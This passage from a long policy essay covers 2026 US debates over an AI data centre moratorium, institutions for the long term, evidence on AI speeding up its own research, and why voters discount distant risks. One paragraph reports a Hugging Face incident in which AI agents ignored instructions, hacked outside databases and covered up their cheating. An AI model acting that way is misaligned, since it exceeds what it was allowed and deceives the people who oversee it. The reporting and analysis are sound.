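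The House version followed in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it covers any facility that companies use for large-scale model development or that exceeds 20 megawatts. The halt could not end until Congress set up government review of AI products before deployment and guaranteed community approval for data centres.

Leicht thinks that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI in any case, because it fits their wider case against corporate power. Safety advocates reached them early and supplied some of the language. He calls the result "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". His reasons are in *Press Play To Continue*, published a few days after the Senate bill:

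- If only the United States stopped, chips, money and researchers would regroup in other countries, beyond the reach of American voters. A pause that worked would need an enforceable treaty.
- A treaty takes years, and politicians want an achievement to campaign on before the primaries. They would pass the domestic half and promise the rest.
- People worried about jobs, bills and the environment have larger lobbies than people worried about extinction, and would win whenever the details forced a choice.
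- An idea that unites the far left with the populist right puts off the moderates whose votes it needs. For them, condemning it is a cheap way to look balanced.

The bill's text supports some of this. A law that made AI perfectly safe would not meet the conditions unless it also dealt with wages and electricity prices. The conditions are also not binding. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the halt lasts until Congress passes legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". In practice, a majority in Congress would decide when AI counted as safe. Companies could meanwhile keep training models in the data centres they already have.

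His political forecast has done less well, though it looked accurate at first. In March, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, and Democratic senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). By late June the House bill had nine co-sponsors, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had endorsed a national moratorium. After the midterms, Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to act on one before they lost their majority, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported. Days later, a group of House Democrats called for the bill's passage, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to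 chair a spending subcommittee.

That is still far from a majority, and Trump could veto the bill. But committee leaders are not a fringe, so Leicht seems to have underestimated how much support the idea could gain.

In the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026), Pingree complains about energy prices, strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. Hawley had earlier sponsored a bill to make data centres supply their own power. If those complaints drive the coalition, a company could answer most of them by building its own power plants and paying for clean water, and still build superintelligence.

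### Leicht's answer on democracy

Leicht's plan would keep the public out of a decision that affects everyone, at least for a time, which he says troubles him. He argues that voters in a republic elect representatives to work on problems during their term, and then judge the record. Officials are only beginning to take advanced AI seriously. He would give them until at least the next presidential election to produce something in what he calls a "low-salience environment", after which the public could judge it.

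For most subjects, it works well to let legislators act and have voters judge the result at the next election. Few people think every technical regulation needs a campaign first, and voters can judge a finished law better than a slogan. This approach works less well for superintelligence, because by 2028 voters might be judging a choice that no election could reverse.

The answer also depends on officials using the time. Leicht's own programme starts with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, followed by independent audits, and adds further rules only where the audits show they are needed. That order may be sensible, but a voter in 2028 might find that officials had taken only the first step.

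Leicht objects to movements that funders have built because they give politicians a false picture of what the public thinks. The coordinated spending he proposes to keep politicians from raising the issue could distort that picture just as much, and voters would find it harder to detect than a demonstration. He does not object in the same way to groups campaigning on narrow issues of their own. He recommends organisations like Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, because they can speak credibly for a definite constituency and are harder for other causes to capture.

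### Staying out and being left out

The most direct reply to Leicht, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, appeared on the forum LessWrong. It argues that a movement against AI is forming whether or not safety advocates join it, so they should join and steer it. If they stay away, they will have no say in its demands or in any law it wins. It also argues that pausing AI is such an obvious idea that other people would have proposed it without the safety advocates, in a version that paid even less attention to extinction.

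The bill partly supports this reply. Leicht had suggested that a broad coalition might drop the export ban, but the bill includes one. According to the official summary quoted in the discussion, the bill requires importing countries to have laws against "existential risks", a phrase unlikely to have come from people worried about electricity costs. Still, sponsors can put anything into a bill that has little chance of passing, and Leicht's prediction is about which provisions survive bargaining, which has not taken place.

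In a response printed with the post, Leicht agrees that the movement will come but disagrees about how much influence safety advocates could have over it. He thinks they might be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to insist on the difficult international part. His critic finds this range implausibly narrow, arguing that the advocates have either too little influence to do much damage or enough to shape the result. But Leicht's middle case is quite ordinary in politics. A small group can often find the few sponsors it needs to put an idea on the agenda, then lack the majority it needs to control the final text.

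The critic also expects the national security establishment to block any pause that binds only the United States, so a pause that passed would be international. Leicht replies that this requires officials who are strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years of negotiation, yet unable or unwilling to kill it. Neither Leicht nor the critic offers a precedent.

Much of the disagreement comes from how likely each side thinks a good outcome is on the present course. Leicht thinks AI is developing in unusually favourable conditions, because progress needs large and visible data centres, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He describes raising AI's political salience as a gamble that widens the range of possible outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% has a lot to lose from it, while someone who puts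 the chance at 5% can lose at most five percentage points and might gain far more. Leicht concedes that people who think doom is very likely will accept almost any movement.

He still maintains that they should reject a pause in one country, because development would resume elsewhere under worse control. This argument persuades only people who think it matters who builds superintelligence. The LessWrong critic expects extinction no matter who builds it, and so would value even a few years' delay.

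### Bodies that outlast elections

Leicht relies on elected politicians to use a quiet period well. Others doubt that politicians can, because they face re-election too soon. In their 2021 chapter *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill put the usual time horizon of elected officials at two to five years. They look for institutions that would keep governments focused on the longer term whoever wins.

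Several governments have tried something of the kind:

| Body | Who serves | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, set up in 1993 and permanent since 2000 | 17 members of parliament | Responds to the government's report on the future once each term, assesses new technology and advises other committees. It does not normally handle bills. |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, in post since 2016 | One person, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years | Reviews how public bodies treat the long term. They must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations or have a good reason not to. The commissioner has no veto. |
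| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 | Expert staff, under a board of 12 members of Congress split evenly between the parties | Studied technologies for congressional committees and set out options. |
| Citizens' assemblies, in many countries | Residents chosen at random to resemble the population | Hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations, which are usually not binding. |

John and MacAskill propose stronger versions. Their research offices would choose their own subjects, and professional associations, rather than politicians, could pick the researchers. The legislature might be required to read the reports and respond.

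The proposed "futures assembly" would be a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people with a mandate to represent future generations. Members would serve full time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, set their own agenda and summon experts. They would not stand for election or raise money, so they would have no campaign interests to protect. Their advice would not bind the government.

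A "posterity impact statement" would work like the environmental assessments that many countries require before a large project. Any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two-to-four-year window would need a published estimate of those effects. Under environmental law, a developer who carries out a poor assessment or breaks its promises can be liable for the damage. Liability would be little use against extinction, but the estimate could still force a government to put its assumptions about superintelligence in writing.

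The most radical proposal is a separate house of the legislature for future generations. Harris, in *Summary*, calls it an "upper house", and John and MacAskill are much more tentative about it than about the other proposals. One variant, in a list called *Institutions for Future Generations*, could not introduce laws and would vote only on matters of long-term importance. It would still be the only body discussed here with the power to stop an elected majority. Whoever decided which matters were long-term would control the veto.

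### Whether they have changed decisions

The best evidence comes from Ireland, where a Citizens' Assembly of 100 members, including the chair, met from 2016 and recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban in a referendum. John and MacAskill credit the assembly with provoking the referendum and with substantially shaping Ireland's climate plan. Campaigners had pressed for repeal for years before the assembly met, but it probably gave cautious parties a way to act on that demand.

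Ireland also shows that a question can be settled outside elections without being kept from voters. Abortion was a highly salient issue, and the whole electorate made the final decision in a referendum, but the assembly kept it from becoming mainly a fight between parties. Superintelligence could be handled similarly, with deliberation followed by a vote, though the United States has no provision for a national referendum.

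The effect of the advice depends heavily on the government that receives it. In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He and his ministers then dropped or weakened many of them, and when the members reconvened in 2021 they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

A more modest case comes from Wales, where the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway relief road near Newport in 2019. The commissioner had publicly opposed the road, but the inspector at the public inquiry had supported it. Drakeford cited the cost, and added that he would have refused the road for its environmental effects even if the money had been available. The commissioner may have strengthened the environmental objection, but the cost was enough to stop the road.

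The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey by a Carnegie commission, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, but this does not show that the reports changed votes in Congress. John and MacAskill also cite an estimate that the office's work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Falling oil prices also weakened the case for synthetic fuels at the time, so the office deserves credit for only part of the savings.

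Finland's committee has kept technology and long-range forecasts on parliament's agenda for three decades, but it is harder to assess because it rarely handles bills, so few votes can be traced to it. John and MacAskill report that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has made the country's civil service more willing to consider unlikely but catastrophic events. But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never been through a change of government.

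None of these cases involves stopping a technology that powerful companies were racing to build.

### Dependence on elected majorities

The obvious objection is that a later majority can abolish any institution created for this purpose. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and cut off the Office of Technology Assessment's funding the next year, even though its board was evenly split between the parties. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, who could delay bills by asking for time to examine them, and let the post lapse after one term. Hungary set up a similar ombudsman in 2008 and merged the post into a general office a few years later. The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer, but Labour, which created the post, led every Welsh government in its first decade.

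A handful of cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest a trade-off between an institution's power and its survival. Finland's committee has outlived many governments and has almost no power to obstruct them. An office able to delay superintelligence would be a much more tempting target than one that writes reports.

Defenders can answer that a majority alarmed by an accident could create an office that kept working after the alarm faded, and that abolishing it would at least take a deliberate act. Central banks show that politicians sometimes leave a powerful body alone for decades. But central banks pursue a goal that most people share and that the banks can measure every month, whereas people disagree on whether superintelligence should exist at all.

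John and MacAskill's proposals still rely partly on elections. They expect research offices to work partly by informing voters, who can then punish short-sighted leaders, and they expect governments to heed a futures assembly because ignoring it would damage their reputation. Both mechanisms depend on public attention, so a government can safely ignore the advice if voters give the long term no weight.

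Citizens' assemblies face a further obstacle in the United States. Recent assemblies have been mostly European and mostly about climate, and *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) finds that senior American decision-makers showed little interest in such assemblies under either Trump or Biden. An American assembly on superintelligence would need a sponsor in government, and its members would need time to learn a subject that keeps changing while they meet.

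An expert office would be easier to start. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that founded it, so Congress could revive the office by voting to fund it, and could close it again with a later vote.

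## The case for campaigning on present effects only

Candidates can also campaign on AI without mentioning superintelligence. They can promise cheaper electricity or tighter rules on automated hiring, and voters can check within a few years whether they delivered. A commenter on Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* thinks campaigners worried about extinction should take this approach too. The commenter argues that people outside AI research cannot tell true fantastic claims from false ones, and that politicians have met many groups that predict catastrophe if nobody funds their cause. The commenter would start from harms that have already happened. For example, a politician who opposes illegal discrimination in hiring might support a law requiring companies to inspect their models for bias, and the inspectors could look for other unintended behaviour at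 the same time.

Another reader replied that people with no background in AI, including the philosopher David Chalmers, have recognised extinction as a serious risk. That shows that experts can persuade some outsiders, but not that outsiders can check the claim for themselves, as a voter would need to do when rival candidates each cite experts.

### A slow transformation

The best-known reasons to expect gradual change come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and object to treating it as a separate species. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane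 or predictable.

Their argument separates three processes that run at different speeds:

- Researchers improve AI methods, sometimes very quickly.
- Companies turn the methods into products that work reliably.
- People and organisations change how they work in order to use the products.

A hospital that could buy a better diagnostic model tomorrow would still have to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

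When the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026, the US economy gave some support to its view that AI would be adopted slowly. Growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But the article concedes that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because a hacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before attacking one. To deal with misuse, it prefers preparing society to withstand attacks, for instance by helping defenders repair software, to restricting what AI companies may release. It also warns that governments which neglect this kind of resilience will end up taking harsher and less effective measures.

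Narayanan and Kapoor write about policy, not campaigns, but a candidate could base a full programme on their view. The legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

The weak point in their case is that the brakes they describe operate mostly outside the AI companies. A company that builds a better model can use it for research the same day, and an intelligence explosion would begin with such research. Narayanan and Kapoor list two relevant essays in *At a glance*. One argues that there is no capability threshold at which AI would have sudden effects. The other reported in August 2026, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Their case depends heavily on how long that remains true.

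### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Other critics, less concerned with timing, argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this argument from two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has certain effects, including more hype and more investment in AI. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from present harms. The paper questions the first premise because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and the second because a bigger industry could just as well attract more scrutiny of its present conduct. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

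In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could end humanity and proposed an antitrust exemption so that companies could slow down together. In October, Trump sat among AI executives and promised "tremendous self-regulation". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, objects in *Slippery slop* that this would leave the companies policing themselves. She recalls that Meta's attempts at self-governance seemed meant mainly to keep the government away. She wants prosecutors and courts to use existing laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection.

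Her complaint is about who makes the rules, though, not how seriously anyone takes the danger. She also asks Congress to consider mandatory tests of advanced AI, which many people who fear extinction want too.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three preregistered online experiments, published in 2025, they showed a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI, some presenting it as a catastrophic risk, some describing its immediate harms and some stressing its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

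This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but weaker evidence about campaigns. Reading a few headlines is different from hearing one message for months. And although people can worry about two things at once, candidates have limited airtime and committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Many election polls also ask people to choose the single most important issue, which the experiments did not do. Extinction could replace jobs as someone's top issue even if they worry about jobs as much as before.

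### Growth and the lead over China

Many in the industry would rather have no alarm of any kind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI will make countries much richer, so each year of delay has a large cost.
2. Frightened voters will demand laws that cause delay.
3. China will not slow down, so the United States would lose its lead and the military advantage that goes with it.

The investor Marc Andreessen made this case in 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. His firm later helped fund the industry's super PACs. The industry is now divided on this. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Nvidia would sell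 fewer chips in a slowdown, so Huang has a financial interest in opposing one, though he could still be right.

The argument has two difficulties. First, if growth has so far been average, most of the promised wealth lies in the future, so the industry is also asking voters to give weight to a distant effect. Second, campaigning on present effects would not prevent the delay. The data centre moratorium could slow American AI more than most safety laws, and much of its support comes from concern about a present effect, electricity prices.

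The claim about China is stronger if AI becomes powerful enough to decide a military contest. But then it also becomes urgent to know who would control it, and whether anyone could. An industry that expects AI to become that powerful can't easily tell voters that superintelligence is science fiction.

### Evidence that transformation is near

Much of this case depends on whether superintelligence is still a long way off. The most visible evidence that it is not comes from mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in 2026 AI systems began solving Millennium Prize Problems, which had stumped mathematicians for decades and each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which it can't do for a business plan or a foreign policy. But the speed of the change may matter more than the subject. OpenAI had been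 giving its models open problems for over a year before one model suddenly began to produce breakthroughs.

The key question about an intelligence explosion is whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on November 5 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. As 80,000 Hours explains, the worry is that a model that speeds up research will bring its successor sooner, and that the successor will do more of the research and bring the next model even sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

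Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to AI. If both central estimates are right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Employees guessed that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

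The evidence of acceleration is open to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run explains part of the jump in test scores, and that the underlying speed-up is about 1.4 times. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that Anthropic removed the evidence METR found most useful shortly before a share offering that the company hoped would value it at $1.4 trillion. Such a company has an interest in appearing to accelerate. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Readers have to trust METR's judgement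 on the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

### Evidence that it is not

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed human input. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. The finding of no speed-up also rests on a survey of only 12 senior staff. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed for a Gladstone AI report that month, expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months.

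At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the company's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may have been describing AI that helps people build the next model, which is compatible with the October findings. An increase of 30% would also be at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies' results are closer than they appear in headlines.

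The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified model, a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield a further improvement *r* times as large, and each later improvement is *r* times the one before. The total grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more, but otherwise levels off at 10% ÷ (1 − *r*). Feedback that is five times too weak has an *r* of 0.2, so the original 10% becomes 12.5% in total.

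Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and says he could be wrong. The value of *r* could also rise as AI takes over more of the research. His argument counts against a singularity more than against transformative AI. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

### OpenAI's data on its models

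OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, gives evidence to both sides. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of how well its models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. For each token (a word or fragment of one), take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its logarithm, and reverse the sign. The average over all tokens is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the scores convert into a typical probability of predicting correctly:

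| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Not yet built | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. But he attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The data therefore don't establish that AI caused the fast progress.

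The measure also has gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training had made the models far more capable. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve partly reflects how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the test data were limited.

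Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he does not know what will appear next. Anyone planning a law around the next generation of models would also have to do so without knowing what those models will be able to do.

### Forecasts and terms of office

Published forecasts vary partly because they predict different events. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR saw a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and that OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028. In METR's February *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used a simple model to estimate that 99% automation would arrive in about 2032. After METR's November report, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according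 to 80,000 Hours. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a timescale of decades.

Individual experts have also changed their minds quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that two months later he compared the changes in his profession to an earthquake.

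The next US president's term ends in January 2033, as do the terms of senators elected in November 2026. Kwa's date falls within both. When most forecasts lay decades ahead, candidates could reasonably leave superintelligence out of their campaigns because it was a matter for another generation. To leave it out for that reason now, they have to argue that Narayanan and Kapoor, or at least Naam, are right.

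### What uncertainty still supports

The argument from uncertainty still applies even if the technology is close. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and the forecasts of 2026 have not converged. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are closer at hand and less sweeping. Its example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents ignored instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. The paper found little evidence that the agents had wills of their own, but people can support better security without settling that question.

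The more an action costs, the more uncertainty counts against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence arriving in a given year would cause a loss of $1 trillion that a safeguard could prevent. (The loss from extinction would be far larger.) A testing programme that costs $1 billion a year is worth having if the chance of arrival that year is above 0.1%. A moratorium that costs $300 billion a year is worth having only if the chance is above 30%. Shlegeris's estimate would just meet that threshold, but most sceptics' estimates would not. Disagreement about the odds is therefore a serious objection to the moratorium but not to the tests.

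A candidate who talks only about present effects could still promise some of the cheaper safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in is reason enough to make companies liable for what their agents do, and to test those agents before release. Such a candidate would find it harder to address how companies use models before releasing them. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were internal and the public had never used them, so no voter had yet felt an effect for a candidate to campaign on.

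## Why voters give distant technology little weight

Many Americans expect AI to end humanity, and nearly all of them still rank at least two other issues above it. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The other figures follow by subtraction:

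| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with between 5 and 6% of everyone else (4 in 73). Expecting AI to kill everyone therefore seems to raise the chance of ranking it highly by only about two percentage points.

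That estimate is uncertain because it comes from subtracting rounded numbers. The 2% could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, or about 30 to 90 people. Depending on the rounding, the belief could raise the ranking by as much as seven points or lower it by nearly four. But under any rounding, about nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two.

The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because AI could be third on many voters' lists of issues. Voters who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may also imagine it centuries away, or may not have thought about it before being asked. Even so, a belief this alarming should carry more weight with voters than it seems to. Research on floods, pensions and climate change suggests four possible reasons why it doesn't. Voters may be impatient, doubt that a policy will work, struggle to picture the danger, or feel that their vote can't affect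 it.

### Impatience

An impatient voter values a benefit less simply because it comes later. The best-known evidence that voters are impatient comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal spending with presidential election results in nearly every US county from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings to estimate how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party.

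Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

This pattern was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in one four-year election cycle, and that the protection kept working afterwards. They assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, so a benefit loses about a third of its value with each cycle of delay. The total is $7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …), or about $15. The next dollar would probably prevent less damage than this average, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

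Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that impatience alone doesn't explain the results. Voters rewarded relief from the year before the election about as much as relief spread over three years, so they weren't just responding to the latest payment. They also rewarded only money that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief spent on public needs such as clearing debris won no votes, although it arrived just as quickly. People notice a payment they receive, but may never hear about preventive work such as strengthening a levee. Impatience could still play a part, because the comparison of years tests how well voters remember past spending, not how much they value future safety.

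People like disaster prevention when researchers tell them about it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. 69% said the government should put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

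Real votes are consistent with this, though there are few of them. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve disaster prevention measures. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with about 75% of all general-election referendums that state legislatures put to voters. Some followed a recent disaster, which probably helped them pass. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, though legislators tend to assume that they prefer relief.

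These findings suggest that voters would reward prevention if they knew who had paid for it, but that in most elections they don't know. This is consistent with the county results. The findings don't solve the puzzle in The Argument's poll, because people can prefer prevention when a researcher raises the subject and still not think of it when they vote.

People remain somewhat impatient even when they have the facts. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of invented policies that would save lives at different times and costs. People were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that saved lives shortly after their own death than one that did so within their lifetime, and 14 points less likely if it did so long after their death. But the number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and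 people preferred a large benefit later to a small one sooner. Support fell steadily with delay, without the sharp drop at the end of the respondent's life that would be expected if people cared only about benefits they would live to see.

Other studies also find a modest role for impatience. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The most patient third or so gave preparedness only about $2 million more than the least patient. *Valuing the Future* (2024) followed a group of Americans from 2010 to 2014. Becoming a parent raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points, perhaps because parents care about the years their children will live through. However, only 187 people in the study became parents, and parenthood could have raised their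 support in ways other than lengthening their time horizon.

### Doubt and distrust

A voter might also care about the future but doubt that a policy will deliver anything. To separate this doubt from impatience, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran an experiment on Social Security, the US public pension, in February 2008. They told 1,067 Americans that the system would run short of money and described a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid larger sacrifices later. Each participant read that the shortfall would start in 5, 10 or 40 years, chosen at random.

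In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), an early version of the analysis, Jacobs and Matthews report that support was 0.10 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the trouble was 40 years away instead of 5. The delay reduced willingness to pay by 18.4 points out of 100 among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, but made no detectable difference among those with more confidence in how it spent money.

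If impatience were the main cause, the delay should have put off both groups. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews found little sign of impatience. They attribute most of the effect to uncertainty about whether policies will work as planned and whether later politicians will keep to them.

The evidence on trust is less solid than this contrast suggests. Jacobs and Matthews tried three survey questions about trust, and only the one about wasted money produced the pattern. Even then, the pattern was clear only when they looked at people's willingness to pay, not when they combined those answers with more general questions about support. They also told some respondents that the reform would be easy to carry out. In their early analysis, this barely changed people's confidence and did not significantly weaken the effect of delay. But *Far-sighted policymaking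 is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), their later summary, reports that it did weaken the effect.

In a 2019 Finnish experiment, by contrast, people with little trust in politicians did not react to delay significantly more than others did. Researchers asked about 830 people to choose between pairs of policies that differed in timing, cost, certainty and other features. Benefits that arrived in 5 to 10 years were as popular as benefits within two years, and a wait of 20 to 30 years reduced a policy's chance of being chosen by only about 4 percentage points. Policies with more certain results were more popular, so the experiment gives more support to doubt about results as an explanation than to distrust of politicians. Finns may also have less reason than Americans to expect a later government to abandon its promises.

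Gilens and colleagues found that strong majorities preferred prevention to relief, even among Americans with low trust in government. This is weaker evidence against distrust as an explanation than it seems, because the same government would spend the money either way. Someone who expects officials to waste half of every dollar can still prefer spending on levees to spending on relief.

A stronger test varies who would carry out a policy, as Jacobs and Matthews did in three experiments in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017). In one, the proposal was always the same small rise in the petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Their summary, *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (2015), reports that support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. Among conservatives, replacing Congress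 with local government doubled support. The tax and the repairs were the same, so the difference came from who would be in charge.

The other two experiments varied the rules. Keeping the tax in a fund that the government could spend only on the stated purpose made people more willing to pay. Giving budget decisions to unelected, nonpartisan officials did little to reassure them. Proposals to hand long-term questions to expert bodies may therefore gain little public support from those bodies' independence, even though it protects them from electoral pressure.

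Voters also doubt that the remedy will work. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the amount they gave to preparedness by about $5 million, from $44 million. By contrast, people who thought a disaster was likely to strike their own county were not reliably more willing to pay for preparation. The Argument's poll also found that belief in the danger had little effect.

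### How the discounts add up

Suppose a law would bring a benefit worth 100 in 20 years. A voter who discounts the future at 3% a year values it at about 55 today. If the voter also sees a 50% chance that the problem is real and a 40% chance that the government will deliver, the value falls to about 11:

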